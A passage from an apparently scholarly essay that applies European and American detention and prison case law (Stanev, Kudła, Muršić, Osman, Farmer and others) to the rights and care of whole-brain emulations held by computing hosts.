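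Neither case settles what a host would owe a healthy emulation, since both patients were mentally ill and at risk of suicide. A healthy emulation is arguably more like Lord Dyson's patient with a physical illness, though that patient can usually call for help or be moved by his family. An emulation with a corrupted memory may have only its host to turn to, so the argument for a protective duty is fairly strong even where the emulation has agreed to everything and is free to leave.

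### Three arrangements

If an emulation owns its computer, alone holds the administrator's passwords and pays a data centre for space and electricity, it is its own host and nobody confines it. Its need for a machine is part of its nature and does not make it confined. Sales and Simler quote Anselm Eldergill, a specialist in mental health law, who wrote that "mere inability is not lack of freedom" when discussing patients in the last stages of dementia.

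An emulation that owned its computer would still have a host if a technician held the passwords. Its position would be closer to that of someone receiving care at home. The parties in the 2026 case could cite no European ruling that such a person had been deprived of liberty, but Sales and Simler thought carers could deprive someone of liberty at home by combining restraint, medication and seclusion. A technician who paused the emulation whenever it complained and blocked its messages between pauses might be doing something comparable.

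A paying customer that has agreed to be hosted and can move to another host is much like a voluntary patient, but it can become confined later. In *Kaganovskyy v. Ukraine* (2023), a man with schizophrenia had entered a care institution voluntarily, and staff transferred him against his will to a closed unit when his condition worsened. The European Court held that this was a deprivation of liberty even though he had agreed to live in the institution. A host might similarly confine a customer by cutting its link to the outside world during a dispute, or by refusing to hand over its file until it pays a bill.

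A research copy is the clearest case of confinement. A laboratory might start an emulation from a checkpoint, run experiments on it, allow it no outside contact and plan to delete it at the end. If the original emulation volunteered before the checkpoint was saved, the copy will remember volunteering and may have expected to be the one that went home. Once the copy says it wants to stop, it is in Stanev's position, and the laboratory cannot rely on the earlier agreement. If the copy stays content, the laboratory can argue from the 2026 ruling that it is not deprived of liberty. That argument is weak, because MIG's carers restricted her for her own protection, while a laboratory confines its copy for research.

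### Consent from before the scan

Many hosts would probably hold a contract signed by the biological original. It might say that the emulation agrees to stay with the company, work for it or never ask for deletion. Whether this is the emulation's own promise seems to depend on whether the emulation is the person who signed. Even enthusiasts disagree about that. The 22 specialists surveyed for *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* thought emulation was the method of reviving a preserved brain most likely to be developed first, but they were divided on whether it could count as revival.

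The detention cases suggest that a court would not have to decide whether the emulation is the same person as the original, because what matters either way is what the emulation wants now. If the emulation is someone new, the original consented on another person's behalf, as Stanev's guardian did, and that does not bind a person who can express his own view. If it is the same person, the contract records what that person once wanted. In *Storck*, a woman had first gone to a clinic with her father and later tried repeatedly to escape. The European Court held that arriving of her own accord did not mean that she had consented to stay.

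Northern Ireland's draft code, which the judges noted still needs revision, also limits advance consent. Someone with capacity can agree to live under very strict arrangements, but she cannot consent in advance to being deprived of her liberty at a time when she may have lost capacity. The people confining her must be able to explain at any moment why they regard her as consenting. If courts applied the same principle to emulations, a clause making consent irrevocable would fail as soon as the emulation objected.

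A person about to be scanned may fear that the emulation will wake up confused and demand deletion within an hour, and may ask the host in advance to ignore that demand. Some psychiatric patients similarly ask doctors, while well, to treat them during a later crisis even if they refuse. Such a request could justify a short delay while someone independent checks whether the emulation is thinking clearly, but not holding an emulation that still wants to leave after a month of lucid thought. The original person's wishes would carry more weight if a fault left the emulation unable to communicate, since the European Court accepts that someone else may sometimes decide for a person whose own wishes nobody can discover.

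### A paused emulation

A paused emulation experiences nothing, so it cannot object to its confinement or suffer from it. Sales and Simler say that a permanently catatonic human patient, who can neither move nor express any view, has no physical liberty to lose, but that a prisoner who is asleep or temporarily unconscious from an injury is still a prisoner. In their view, judges in such cases should consider how likely the person is to wake up and whether he would then object to being held. They would also have judges presume that an unconscious hospital patient is not detained, unless there is evidence to the contrary.

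A paused emulation is more like the sleeping prisoner than the catatonic patient, because its host could wake it in moments. The draft code has a useful question for patients who are too ill to leave, which is whether anyone would stop them if they could go. A court could likewise ask whether the host would let the emulation leave once it was running again. If the emulation had agreed to a week's pause for repairs and could leave afterwards, it would be like a patient under anaesthetic. If the host had paused it to end an argument about leaving, the pause would be part of the confinement, much as sedation was for H.L.

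The most difficult case is a host that never intends to restart the emulation. The emulation stays unconscious only because the host has chosen to leave it so, though the host might argue that it will not realistically wake and so has no liberty to lose. It would be odd if a host could end a detention by deciding to make it permanent. The emulation also loses something even though it feels nothing, since most of the people it knew could die during a pause of thirty years.

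If a host keeps last night's checkpoint as a backup of an emulation that is running freely elsewhere, it is hard to call the checkpoint a detainee. It is much easier once the running emulation is gone and only the checkpoint remains.

### What a right to leave would require

A guard can release a prisoner by unlocking a door. If a host ended an emulation's program, the emulation would stop rather than go free, and it would cease to exist if the host kept no copy. A court that found an emulation unlawfully confined would therefore have to order a transfer.

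A host that has a tool for exporting an emulation and refuses to use it is, in the ordinary sense, preventing the emulation from leaving. The host might object that it owes no such help, because the emulation is unable to leave and the host is not stopping it. Sales and Simler hold that carers do not deprive people of liberty when those people cannot leave because of their own condition. But they were describing people too disabled even to form the idea of leaving, and they left open whether a mentally alert person might have a right to help with moving around. They also accepted that a state may sometimes have to supply a wheelchair or other aid that enables someone to leave, and an export tool would serve a similar purpose for an emulation.

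The export would have to include everything the emulation needs to run as itself, including the current strengths of its connections and the body simulator, without which it might wake up unable to see or move. At the one to three petabytes of memory that Zanichelli and colleagues estimate for a human-scale model, sending the file over a network link of ten gigabits a second would take nine to 28 days. If most of the file describes connections that change slowly, the host could copy those while the emulation runs, then pause it and send only what has changed.

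Sending an emulation to a new host makes a copy, so if the old host leaves its version running, one emulation is still confined there. A safer procedure would be to pause the emulation, complete the transfer and check that the two files match before starting it at the new host. Once the new host confirmed that the emulation was running properly, the old host would erase its paused version and any checkpoints, because it could otherwise restart one and confine somebody who remembers being about to leave.

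An encrypted file is useless without its key, so a host that kept the key would have much the same hold over an emulation as the care home's director had over Stanev by keeping his papers. A trustee outside the host's control could keep the key instead. Storing it in the emulation's own memory would not solve the problem, because the host might be able to read it there. The emulation would also need a way to ask the trustee for a transfer without relying on the host to pass on the message.

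Finally, a hosted mind that is allowed to leave is still confined if it has nowhere else to go. *Amuur v. France* (1996) concerned four Somali asylum seekers whom French border police had held at a Paris airport for twenty days. France argued that they could have flown out at any time. The European Court answered that this freedom was only theoretical if no other country offering comparable protection would take them in. Similarly, an emulation with an open file format and its own key could not leave its host if only one company had a machine large enough to run it. This is quite likely for early human emulations, which may each need a data centre.

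In *N. v. Romania*, a Romanian court had ordered a psychiatric hospital in August 2016 to arrange a patient's move to suitable accommodation in the community. None was ready, and he agreed to stay until the authorities found some. The European Court held that he was still entitled to safeguards leading to his release without unjustified delay, and that his continued detention violated Article 5. By analogy, the case suggests that a host ordered to release an emulation that nobody else could yet run would have to keep it running, or paused if it preferred, while the search for another host went on. The court would also have to set the speed factor, because the host could otherwise make the wait longer for the emulation by running it faster.

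## What a custodian must provide

A host decides how an emulation lives until it is transferred, which may never happen. Courts have defined what custodians owe the people they hold mainly through cases in which a prison or hospital provided too little. The European rulings rest on Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which forbids torture and inhuman or degrading treatment and allows no exceptions. American courts apply different tests, and the United Nations has written a detailed code for prisons. All of these standards concern people with bodies, so applying any of them to a host requires inference.

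### Living conditions

Andrzej Kudła, who suffered from depression, repeatedly tried to kill himself while awaiting trial in a Polish prison. He complained that the prison had not given him adequate psychiatric treatment. In *Kudła v. Poland* (2000), the European Court's Grand Chamber ruled that a state must hold people in conditions compatible with human dignity. It must not cause them more distress or hardship than detention unavoidably involves, and it must adequately secure their health and well-being, given the practical demands of imprisonment. The state has no general duty to release a sick detainee or move him to a civil hospital. According to inimoigustegiid.ee's summary, *Kudla vs. Poola*, Kudła lost his complaint about treatment because he had regularly sought and obtained medical attention.

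The word "unavoidably" would make this standard stricter for a host than for a prison. Locked doors and shared cells cause some hardship however well the staff behave. But running an emulation does not require cold, noise or a bad mattress, so a host that inflicted them could not easily blame the practical demands of computing.

Sixteen years later, the court added a numerical threshold for floor space to the standard in *Muršić v. Croatia* (2016), which concerned a man in a crowded prison at Bjelovar. The Grand Chamber held that holding a prisoner in a shared cell with less than 3 square metres of floor space creates a strong presumption that the state has violated Article 3. The government can normally rebut the presumption only by showing that the reductions in space were short, occasional and minor, that the prisoner had enough freedom of movement and activities outside the cell, and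 that the prison was otherwise suitable. The court's press release, *Detention for 27 days in personal space* (2016), reports that the judges unanimously found a violation for 27 days in the summer of 2010 but, by ten votes to seven, found none for other, non-consecutive periods below 3 square metres.

The majority would not reduce the question to a calculation of floor space. In a passage reproduced by Lexploria, some partly dissenting judges thought that, for practical reasons, a clear number was unavoidable as a starting point.

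Floor space means little to an emulation, since a host could add a simulated garden with almost no extra computing power. Computing power is the scarce resource in a data centre. A host with too many emulations for its machines would have to slow them down, which they might not notice, or simplify their models, which could blur their sight or numb their hands. A presumption like the one in *Muršić* would therefore be more useful if it set a minimum quality for the simulated body and senses, though nobody yet knows what that minimum should be.

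A custodian can breach Article 3 without meaning to humiliate anyone. LawEuro (2019) reproduces a summary of a case in which the television and cell light were always on, the cell was overrun with cockroaches and ants, and a prisoner lost his toenails to infection. The court saw no sign that anyone intended to humiliate him but found the conditions degrading. A host that neglected an emulation's surroundings through indifference could not defend itself by saying it meant no harm.

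The Nelson Mandela Rules, formally the United Nations' *Standard Minimum Rules for the Treatment of Prisoners*, require that prisoners have a separate bed, nourishing food at the usual hours and drinking water whenever they need it. The General Assembly adopted the current version in 2015. It is not a treaty, but courts and inspectors often consult it. The rules describe prisons as a field in which thought is "constantly developing" and allow new practices that respect their principles.

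An emulation needs no food, but it may still feel hungry. If the body simulator sends the brain model signals of an empty stomach and never those of a full one, the emulation could feel starved indefinitely without dying. Anders Sandberg, quoted in BioEdge, would assume by default that an emulated system could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. On that assumption, a host should provide sleep, warmth and variety because the brain's donor needed them. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* raises the possibility that virtual worlds could be too boring to live in.

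A host's most basic duty would be to keep the emulation running and its data intact. If the power fails, the emulation loses everything since its last checkpoint, though it feels no gap. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg describes such losses as "partial deaths" that do not seem as bad as ordinary death. Faster emulations lose more. With hourly checkpoints, an emulation running at 1,000 times real time can lose 1,000 subjective hours, or about six weeks. To keep the loss within one subjective hour, the host would have to save a checkpoint every 3.6 seconds, and a human-scale model may fill a petabyte or more. A host that cannot save that quickly should run the emulation more slowly.

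Undetected data corruption is worse than an outage, because the damaged emulation keeps running. A few wrong values in a brain model might show up only as a low mood, for which the emulation blames itself. Engineers can detect such errors by running the same program on two machines and comparing the results. But if the program is a conscious emulation, the second run may create a second person who suffers whatever the first one does.

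### Treatment the person can use

Belgium confined René Rooman, a sex offender with a serious mental disorder, in a specialist institution from 2004. He spoke only German, one of the country's three official languages, but the institution had no German-speaking staff. In *Rooman v. Belgium* (2019), the European Court's Grand Chamber found that Belgium had subjected him to degrading treatment for over thirteen years. The vote was sixteen to one, according to the case note *The mentally ill prisoner must receive his treatment*.

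The Grand Chamber also found that Belgium had breached Article 5, because confinement for mental illness must serve a therapeutic purpose. A smaller panel had found no such breach in 2017, because the obstacle to treatment was unrelated to the nature of the institution.

From August 2017, Belgium offered Rooman a German-speaking psychiatrist, monthly meetings with a psychologist, and an interpreter for his visits to the doctor. He was not very receptive, according to Lexploria's summary of the judgment, and the court found no further violation of Article 3. A custodian must therefore offer treatment that the person can use, but need not guarantee a cure.

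A host could easily repeat Belgium's mistake. Its help desk might accept only spoken requests, which an emulation that had lost its speech could not make, or its engineers might study error logs without asking the emulation how it felt. Speed could be as much of a barrier as language. For an emulation running 1,000 times faster than a human, a psychiatrist's one-minute answer would seem to last nearly seventeen hours, so the host would have to slow the emulation down for the appointment.

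Under the United Nations rules, prisoners should receive free health care of the same standard as people outside. For emulations, the natural comparison is between those a host holds captive and those that pay for its services. If an engineer repairs a paying emulation's faulty memory within a day, a research copy with the same fault should not wait a year. This comparison would not help the first emulation, because there would be no paying emulations to compare it with. A court could instead ask what repairs the host would make if it stood to earn a great deal of money by keeping the emulation in good working order.

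American courts demand less of prisons. In *Estelle v. Gamble*, a Texas prisoner, J. W. Gamble, had hurt his back when a bale of cotton fell on him. Medical staff saw him seventeen times in three months, and the U.S. Supreme Court thought that failing to order an X-ray was malpractice at most. Under the Court's test of deliberate indifference, a prisoner must show both how bad his care was and what officials knew and disregarded. An emulation could rarely get evidence of what its host's engineers knew.

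Involuntary patients have a somewhat stronger claim. Nicholas Romeo suffered repeated injuries and long periods of restraint at a Pennsylvania institution, and the trial court applied the prisoners' test to his claim, according to PastPaperHero's *Youngberg v. Romeo*. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that test for patients and held that Romeo had a right to reasonably safe conditions, freedom from unreasonable restraint and whatever minimal training he needed to secure them. Judges must ask whether a qualified professional exercised judgment, and they presume that the professional's decision was valid. LexPlug's *Youngberg v. Romeo* states that liability requires a substantial departure from accepted professional judgment, practice or standards.

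The professional-judgment test would protect the first emulations poorly. The test compares a decision with a profession's accepted methods, but nobody has practised emulation medicine, so an engineer would have few if any accepted methods to depart from. The engineer would probably also work for the host. *Youngberg* also shields individual professionals from damages if a lack of money kept them from meeting their normal standards. The European approach suits emulations better because it depends on what the person actually received.

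### Damaged early emulations

The first emulations may need more care than any that follow. Sandberg warned in Live Science that flawed scans might produce "brain-damaged emulations we have a duty to take care of". He thought researchers might be ethically forbidden to switch them off, and he was unsure whether they could store them and try to make a better version. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, quoted in Gizmodo, compared creating the first conscious software to engineering infants with cognitive deficits for research. He added that such minds would have no representatives on any ethics committee.

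*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes a hypothetical company in 2080 that builds a mind called Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. After the equivalent of several million years of biological processing, Emma reaches a state like dreaming or psychosis, with a disjointed stream of sensations and emotions. Making Emma coherent takes another million years or so of trial and error. Emma is a blend of many people, so it is not an emulation in the sense used here, but a poor scan of a single brain could leave an emulation in a similar condition.

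Romeo's case is the closest legal parallel. The institution owed him safety and some training even though nobody expected to cure him. If a damaged emulation is a person, its host would likewise owe it a calm environment, relief from pain and help with communication, even if it could not be repaired. This duty would be expensive, since the emulation might need a data centre for as long as it ran. A responsible host would set aside money for that care before switching on its first emulation.

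Pausing a damaged emulation would stop its suffering and save most of the cost of running it. *Rooman* suggests that a custodian cannot keep someone for years without offering treatment, even if that person is secure and well fed. By analogy, a pause could count as care while engineers worked on a repair and someone independent checked their progress. Storing the emulation indefinitely with nobody working on a repair would be abandonment. A pause would at least let the host postpone deciding whether such a life was worth continuing.

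The host also could not discharge its duty to a damaged emulation by making a better scan of the donor. A healthy second emulation would not help the first, just as curing one twin does not help the other. Each failed attempt could add another person to the host's care. Bradley and Saad make the related point that backups may reduce wrongful destruction but multiply wrongful creation.

### Company, and which clock to follow

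The United Nations rules define solitary confinement as 22 hours or more a day without meaningful human contact. They prohibit *prolonged* solitary confinement, which lasts more than 15 consecutive days. A prison may use shorter periods only in exceptional cases and as a last resort, and it must keep them as brief as possible and subject to independent review.

An emulation would probably need company too. *Replication Ethics* concedes that a single emulated life in isolation might be miserable, and suggests emulating a whole community instead. If emulations are persons, another human emulation would count as human contact. Scripted characters in a simulated town would be cheaper but would not count, however convincing they were, and a host that passed them off as people would be deceiving the emulation about its whole social life.

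The 15-day limit produces odd results when an emulation runs fast. At a speed factor of 1,000, fifteen subjective days last

15 × 24 × 60 minutes ÷ 1,000 = 21.6 minutes.

A network fault during a lunch break could therefore put an emulation through prolonged solitary confinement before anyone noticed. Slow emulations have the opposite problem. Bradley and Saad mention a supercomputer model of a human-scale cerebellum that ran 600 times slower than the activity it modelled. For a whole-brain emulation at that speed, fifteen subjective days would take almost 25 years.

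Solitary confinement, pain and restraint do harm because people experience them, so limits on them should follow subjective time. Rules meant to preserve someone's place in the outside world should follow outside time, since friends age and court deadlines pass however fast the emulation runs. Some rules have to follow both, and the host must then obey whichever limit comes first. The table applies this proposal to a few duties, with illustrative periods where the law gives none.

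| Duty | Clock | Effect at a speed factor of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| End isolation within 15 days | Subjective | The host has 21.6 minutes |
| Respond to severe pain within a minute | Subjective | The host has 0.06 seconds, so software must respond |
| Allow a family visit every week | Both | A visit each outside week comes once in about 19 subjective years |
| Review a restriction within a day | Both | A reviewer who takes an outside day keeps the emulation waiting for 2.7 subjective years |
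| Limit the length of a pause | Outside | None, because a paused emulation has a speed factor of 0 |

No human reviewer could examine a case of isolation in 21.6 minutes, let alone in the 86 seconds that a subjective day lasts at that speed. But if the host had to reduce the speed factor to 1 as soon as it isolated an emulation, a subjective day would last a real day, and a reviewer could examine the case in time. A host could also program its machines to slow or pause an emulation automatically whenever the emulation's link to other people failed.

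An emulation does not experience a pause as it would isolation. Fifteen days alone can change a brain, whereas an emulation resumes from a fifteen-day pause in the same state it was in before. It still misses fifteen days of outside events, which may include a funeral or a court hearing, so a pause without consent needs its own justification and time limit.

Pauses and checkpoints could also help a host evade the limit on isolation. If an emulation spends ten days alone, a week paused and another ten days alone, it experiences twenty consecutive days of solitude, and a court should count them that way. If the host instead isolates it for fourteen days, restores the checkpoint from the first morning and begins again, the emulation never accumulates more than fourteen days of harm, so the medical reason for the limit is weaker. But the emulation still lived through each period of isolation,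 and the host would need to show that each was a last resort.

### Restraint and treatment without consent

In *Herczegfalvy v. Austria* (1992), the European Court of Human Rights held that doctors may forcibly treat patients who are "entirely incapable of deciding for themselves". A measure that is therapeutically necessary by established medical principles is generally not inhuman or degrading, but the necessity must be convincingly shown to the court. Staff at an Austrian psychiatric hospital had force-fed István Herczegfalvy, given him antipsychotic drugs and handcuffed him to a security bed. The judges found the length of the restraint worrying but accepted that the psychiatric principles of the time justified it. However, they found that the hospital had violated his right to correspondence, because the law it relied on to control his letters was far too vague.

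The court has since looked much more closely at how long restraint lasts. In February 2013, Danish staff strapped Niels Lund Aggerholm, who had paranoid schizophrenia and convictions for violence, to a bed for 22 hours and 50 minutes. He had walked to the room and lain down by himself. According to his medical notes, he was calm by evening and slept through the night. At one point, nearly twelve hours passed between doctors' checks. In the morning a doctor judged it safe to release him, but staff took another hour and a half to do so.

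In *Aggerholm v. Denmark* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that strapping a psychiatric patient down had at first been the only way to prevent imminent harm. But it found a violation because the Danish courts had not addressed several issues crucial to whether keeping him strapped down for so long was strictly necessary.

*Makki v. Denmark* (2026) extends this to a much more dangerous patient, Abdeelhadi Abbas Makki, who had stabbed a nurse nine times with a fork. He did not dispute the first two days of restraint, but the hospital then kept him strapped down for another 11 days and 11 hours while he waited for a transfer to a high-security facility. The European Court held that Denmark had not sufficiently proved that the additional restraint was strictly necessary. A Danish court that heard his case took it as settled that a lack of staff can never justify mechanical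 restraint. The Danish Supreme Court had already found a breach in a case where a shortage of space led to even longer restraint (*Physical restraint for nine months amounted to an infringement of Article 3*, 2021).

An emulation cannot physically attack an engineer, but it might attack other emulations in a shared world or do damage through a network. Its host could stop either almost instantly by closing a connection, so immobilising its simulated body would hardly ever be strictly necessary to protect others. A crash in the body simulator could also leave the emulation awake and unable to move. At a speed factor of 1,000, 82 seconds of this would feel as long to the emulation as Aggerholm's entire restraint. *Makki* suggests that the host could not excuse a longer delay in fixing the crash by saying that it was short of engineers.

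Forced treatment would also be hard to justify, because *Herczegfalvy* relies on the established principles of medicine, and none yet exist for emulations. Psychiatrists can testify about what a drug does to human brains, but a host that directly altered an emulation's memories would have no comparable body of experience to draw on.

### Changing the mind instead of the conditions

A host could undermine most of these duties by editing the emulation's mind. It could make a lonely emulation stop wanting company, and remove boredom, grief or the wish to leave in the same way. Judges have been able to treat distress as evidence of bad conditions because a prison can sedate someone but cannot make him sincerely content with a bare cell while he stays otherwise alert. A successful edit would leave no distress to serve as evidence.

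*Herczegfalvy* would not authorise the edit, because loneliness in solitary confinement is not an illness and a lucid emulation can decide for itself. But an edit without medical justification does not automatically violate Article 3. Ill-treatment normally has to reach a minimum level of severity, which judges assess largely by the suffering it causes, and a painless edit might cause none. In *Bouyid v. Belgium* (2015), however, the Grand Chamber held that police had degraded two young men by slapping them, even though neither was seriously hurt, because the slaps diminished their dignity while they were under police control. Rewriting an emulation's desires for the host's convenience seems a more serious affront to dignity than a slap, so it could violate Article 3 even if it caused no suffering.

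Article 8 of the Convention, which protects private life, would be a stronger basis. It covers physical and psychological integrity, and the state must justify any compulsory treatment even if the patient comes to no harm. In *X v. Finland* (2012), the European Court found a violation because Finnish law gave a patient too little protection against arbitrary forced medication. A host that edited an emulation without its consent would find it very hard to meet such a requirement, if the Convention applied at all.

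Rules that measure conditions directly are also much harder to evade than rules that depend on distress. An emulation that spends 22 hours a day without human contact is in solitary confinement even if its host has made it enjoy solitude. *Kudła*'s limit on distress and hardship would protect it less than a rule on hours of contact. If lawmakers ever write standards for hosts, they will have a strong reason to set minimums for contact and sensory quality, as *Muršić* did for floor space.

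The host could reply that these limits serve human needs that the edited emulation no longer has. Philosophers have discussed similar cases. Bradley and Saad describe Steve Petersen's "Person-o-matic", an imaginary machine that makes people who want above all to serve us. Petersen thinks making such people would be permissible. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza imagine Sun Probe, a conscious instrument that joyfully plunges into the sun because its makers designed it to want to.

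Bradley and Saad doubt that either case would excuse the treatment of Emma, whose makers cannot give her the right values from the start and have to shape them over a long process. Emma would have to consent to that process before it had shaped her to consent. They add that evidence of informed consent should be especially strong when a serious intervention mainly benefits someone else, as with donating a kidney to a stranger.

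Their argument is even stronger for an emulation of one particular person. Sun Probe never wanted anything else, but an emulation starts out with its donor's ordinary attachments and needs. If a host edits out a lonely emulation's wish for company, the emulation already had a claim to company before the edit. Removing the wish does not satisfy that claim, any more than a hospital feeds a hungry patient by suppressing his appetite.

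Some edits would still be legitimate. An emulation might ask to lose a phobia, or to have a pain signal blocked while engineers repair its simulated leg. Sandberg has suggested giving emulated animals virtual painkillers or omitting their pain systems. Bradley and Saad warn that disabling Emma's pain centre would probably impair its ability to function, and that a company has an incentive to prevent the appearance of suffering rather than suffering itself. Blocking a pain signal is therefore easiest to defend when the host is also repairing the cause and has kept an unedited checkpoint.

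The most difficult case is a damaged emulation that is in constant distress and cannot say what it wants. *Herczegfalvy* concerned patients who were equally unable to decide, and by analogy an edit could be lawful if the host convincingly showed that it was therapeutically necessary. The donor's brain provides a rough guide. An edit that brings the emulation closer to the way that brain worked is plausibly a repair, while one that gives it a tolerance for solitude the donor never had is probably for the host's benefit. However, the donor may have had an illness that the emulation would like to be rid of, and the guide is no help with a mind like Emma's, which was never a copy of any particular person.

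## The duty to protect against known dangers

An emulation whose needs are met could still be harmed by a thief, a malicious engineer or another emulation. Custodians do not have to prevent every such harm. The European Court of Human Rights used a case about police officers to decide how much authorities must do, and later applied the same test to prisons and hospitals.

In 1987, staff at a London school told the police that a teacher named Paget-Lewis had formed a disturbing attachment to a pupil, Ahmet Osman. Somebody stole files from the school and vandalised the Osmans' home. The family alleged that Paget-Lewis told education officials he might "do a sort of Hungerford", a reference to a mass shooting that summer. In March 1988 he shot Ahmet and killed the boy's father, Ali.

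### The *Osman* test

In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights held that the right to life, Article 2 of the Convention, can oblige authorities to protect a particular person from someone else's crimes. Authorities breach this operational duty if they knew or ought to have known that the person's life was in real and immediate danger, and failed to take reasonable steps within their powers that could be expected to prevent the harm.

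The Osmans lost this part of their case because they could not point to a moment when the police should have realised that the family's lives were at immediate risk. None of the vandalism was life-threatening, and nothing linked Paget-Lewis to it. A psychiatrist had seen him three times and judged that he was not mentally ill. If Paget-Lewis did mention Hungerford, he more likely had the deputy headmaster in mind than the Osmans.

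The British government had argued for a much narrower duty, which the police would breach only through gross negligence or wilful disregard. The court rejected this as too rigid to protect people in practice, but it judged the police only on what they could have worked out at the time.

The family also listed steps the police could have taken, such as searching the teacher's home or having him detained under mental health law. The court answered that the police reasonably believed they lacked the evidence to use those powers, and it doubted that using them would have stopped him. More generally, it said the duty must not impose "an impossible or disproportionate burden" on authorities, who have limited resources, cannot predict what people will do, and must respect the rights of suspects.

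A prison can usually do more to protect someone than a police force can, because it decides who shares a cell and has staff on the landing all night. *Article 2 Suicide* (2025), a guide by the registry of the European Court of Human Rights, explains that prisons must protect detainees even from themselves because the authorities have exclusive control over them. As part of the systemic duty, the guide also lists a separate duty to have an effective regulatory framework. A host that gave all its engineers the same password would breach a duty of this kind even if nobody had yet misused the password. Its operational duty would arise once the access records showed one engineer repeatedly opening an emulation's memories at night.

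### Three deaths in prison

Police arrested Christopher Edwards in November 1994 after he made what Statewatch's *UK* calls "inappropriate" suggestions to women in the street. Doctors had tentatively diagnosed him with schizophrenia. Chelmsford prison first held him alone, then put Richard Linford, who had schizophrenia, in the same cell, and Linford killed him the next day.

In *Edwards v. United Kingdom* (2002), the European Court of Human Rights held that the authorities had failed to protect Edwards's life. According to Mental Health Law Online's *Edwards v UK 46477/99 [2002] ECHR 303*, nobody passed on existing information that identified Linford as dangerous, and the prison screened him inadequately. A minister's written answer in Hansard's *human rights* (2002) attributes the failure to share information to "various agencies". An institution therefore cannot defend itself by saying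 that no single employee had all the information. Poor systems can also cause a breach of the operational duty, since a prison will not act on warnings it does not collect.

Mark Keenan, who had a chronic mental disorder with psychotic episodes, arrived at Exeter Prison in April 1993. Staff found a noose in his cell, returned him to the hospital wing and checked on him every fifteen minutes. After a change in his medication, he assaulted two officers. On 14 May, nine days before he expected to go home, the prison punished him with seven days' segregation and 28 extra days in custody. He killed himself the next day.

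Joselito Renolde cut his arms in a French prison on 2 July 2000, and a psychiatric team diagnosed an acute delirious episode. Three days later he received the maximum penalty of 45 days in a punishment cell. He told a guard that he could hear his son talking to him at night, and in a letter he drew himself crucified on a tomb. Staff gave him his antipsychotic medicine twice a week without checking whether he took it. He had not taken it for at least two days when he killed himself on 20 July.

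The European Court of Human Rights found no breach of the right to life in *Keenan v. United Kingdom* (2001) but found one in *Renolde v. France* (2008). In both cases it held that the prison knew of a real risk of suicide, though the immediacy of the risk varied. The prisons differed in how they responded. The court noted that Exeter prison had put Keenan in hospital care and under watch when he seemed suicidal, whereas nobody appears to have discussed sending Renolde to a psychiatric institution, even though his psychosis was acute and Keenan's was mild. The court also concluded that the failure to supervise Renolde's medication had played a part in his death. Judge Villiger regarded the medication as the crucial issue (*Case of Renolde v. France, Concurring Opinion of Judge Villiger*, 2008).

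The contrast is not entirely convincing. Both prisons punished a mentally ill man with isolation shortly before he died, and Keenan's medical notes were blank for his last ten days. The court treated the failings in Keenan's case as inhuman and degrading treatment under Article 3, but it was unwilling to say that they had caused his death, because nobody knew why he had killed himself.

Renolde's guards checked on him every half hour during the day, and the psychiatric team saw him ten times in under three weeks. A host could monitor an emulation with a spreading memory fault just as closely and still breach its duty if nobody tried to repair the fault.

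### Actual knowledge in American law

American prisoners have to prove more. Federal authorities held Dee Farmer, a transgender woman, in men's prisons, and in March 1989 they transferred her to a penitentiary in Indiana. She said that within two weeks another prisoner beat and raped her in her cell. A trial court rejected her claim, concluding that the officials she sued had not known of any danger because she had never told them she feared for her safety.

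The U.S. Supreme Court's *Farmer v. Brennan* (1994) also requires actual knowledge. An official violates the Eighth Amendment only if he knows that a prisoner faces a substantial risk of serious harm and fails to take reasonable measures against it. The Court rejected a "should have known" test, reasoning that the amendment forbids punishments and that failing to notice a danger is not punishment.

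Even so, the Court sent Farmer's case back, because the trial court might have given too much weight to her silence. If a risk was obvious, jurors may infer that an official knew of it. An official who knew that prisoners like Farmer were in danger is liable even if he could not have guessed who would attack her. He also cannot escape liability by refusing to verify a danger he strongly suspects.

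Whether a host must have known of a danger, or only should have known, matters for emulations because victims may not be able to complain. If an engineer torments an emulation and then restores a checkpoint from the day before, the emulation won't remember the abuse and can't report it. Under *Farmer*, its lawyer would have to show that somebody at the host was aware of the risk. Under *Osman*, it could be enough that the engineer's visits were in the access records and a competent host would have read them.

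### Dangers to an emulation

The rest of this application is inference. Suppose a researcher warns a host that criminals are exploiting a flaw in its software. The risk is now real and immediate, and the host has a list of every emulation exposed to it. The host should repair the flaw and, if that will take days, disconnect the emulations or offer to pause them until the repair is done. Pausing could also protect them from theft, because the host can encrypt a paused emulation and remove the key, while a running one normally has to stay unencrypted somewhere in the machine.

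The disproportionate-burden limit would excuse a host that was breached through a flaw nobody had discovered. But Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, warn that cybersecurity breaches could amount to mass murder in a largely digital society, and that one attack might exploit a weakness many minds share. The systemic duty should therefore require hosts to separate their machines so that a single break-in does not reach everyone.

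The court's registry guide cites *Jeanty v. Belgium* (2020), in which the right to life applied to a prisoner who had survived his suicide attempts without life-threatening injuries. By analogy, a host's duty would cover an attack that erases an emulation, even if the host argues that the emulation's life is not in danger because it might be restored from a surviving checkpoint.

Misuse by staff is harder to spot, because engineers need deep access to do ordinary repairs. One team may know that an engineer has been copying files, while the help desk knows that an emulation has complained of missing hours. *Edwards* suggests that the host ought to connect the two. The host could also require a second engineer to approve any access to an emulation's memory, and keep the records where neither engineer can alter them.

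Illicit copying fits the *Osman* test less well, because the test requires an identified person at risk. Bostrom and Shulman liken the piracy of digital minds to kidnapping and human trafficking, but the emulation left behind may be unharmed and never learn of the theft. The copy is in danger, but it does not exist until the thief makes it. The best answer seems to be that the host can identify the emulation whose file is about to be copied, and that the copy will wake up remembering that emulation's whole life. It would be perverse if the host owed nothing to either of them. The original may also be in danger, since a thief could experiment on the copy to find psychological weaknesses that the two share.

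Once a stolen copy is running on somebody else's hardware, the host can do little except report the theft and help trace the copy, so almost all useful protection has to come earlier. The duty should cover serious ill-treatment as well as death, because a thief may not want to delete the copy. The European Court applies a similar test to known risks of ill-treatment under Article 3.

A host that places two emulations in a shared world is in much the same position as Chelmsford prison. It should find out whether either has a record of violence and pass that information to whoever decides where they live. Separating them at the first sign of trouble imposes almost no burden. Keeping the suspected aggressor alone for months is harder to justify, because he may be innocent and isolation would harm him.

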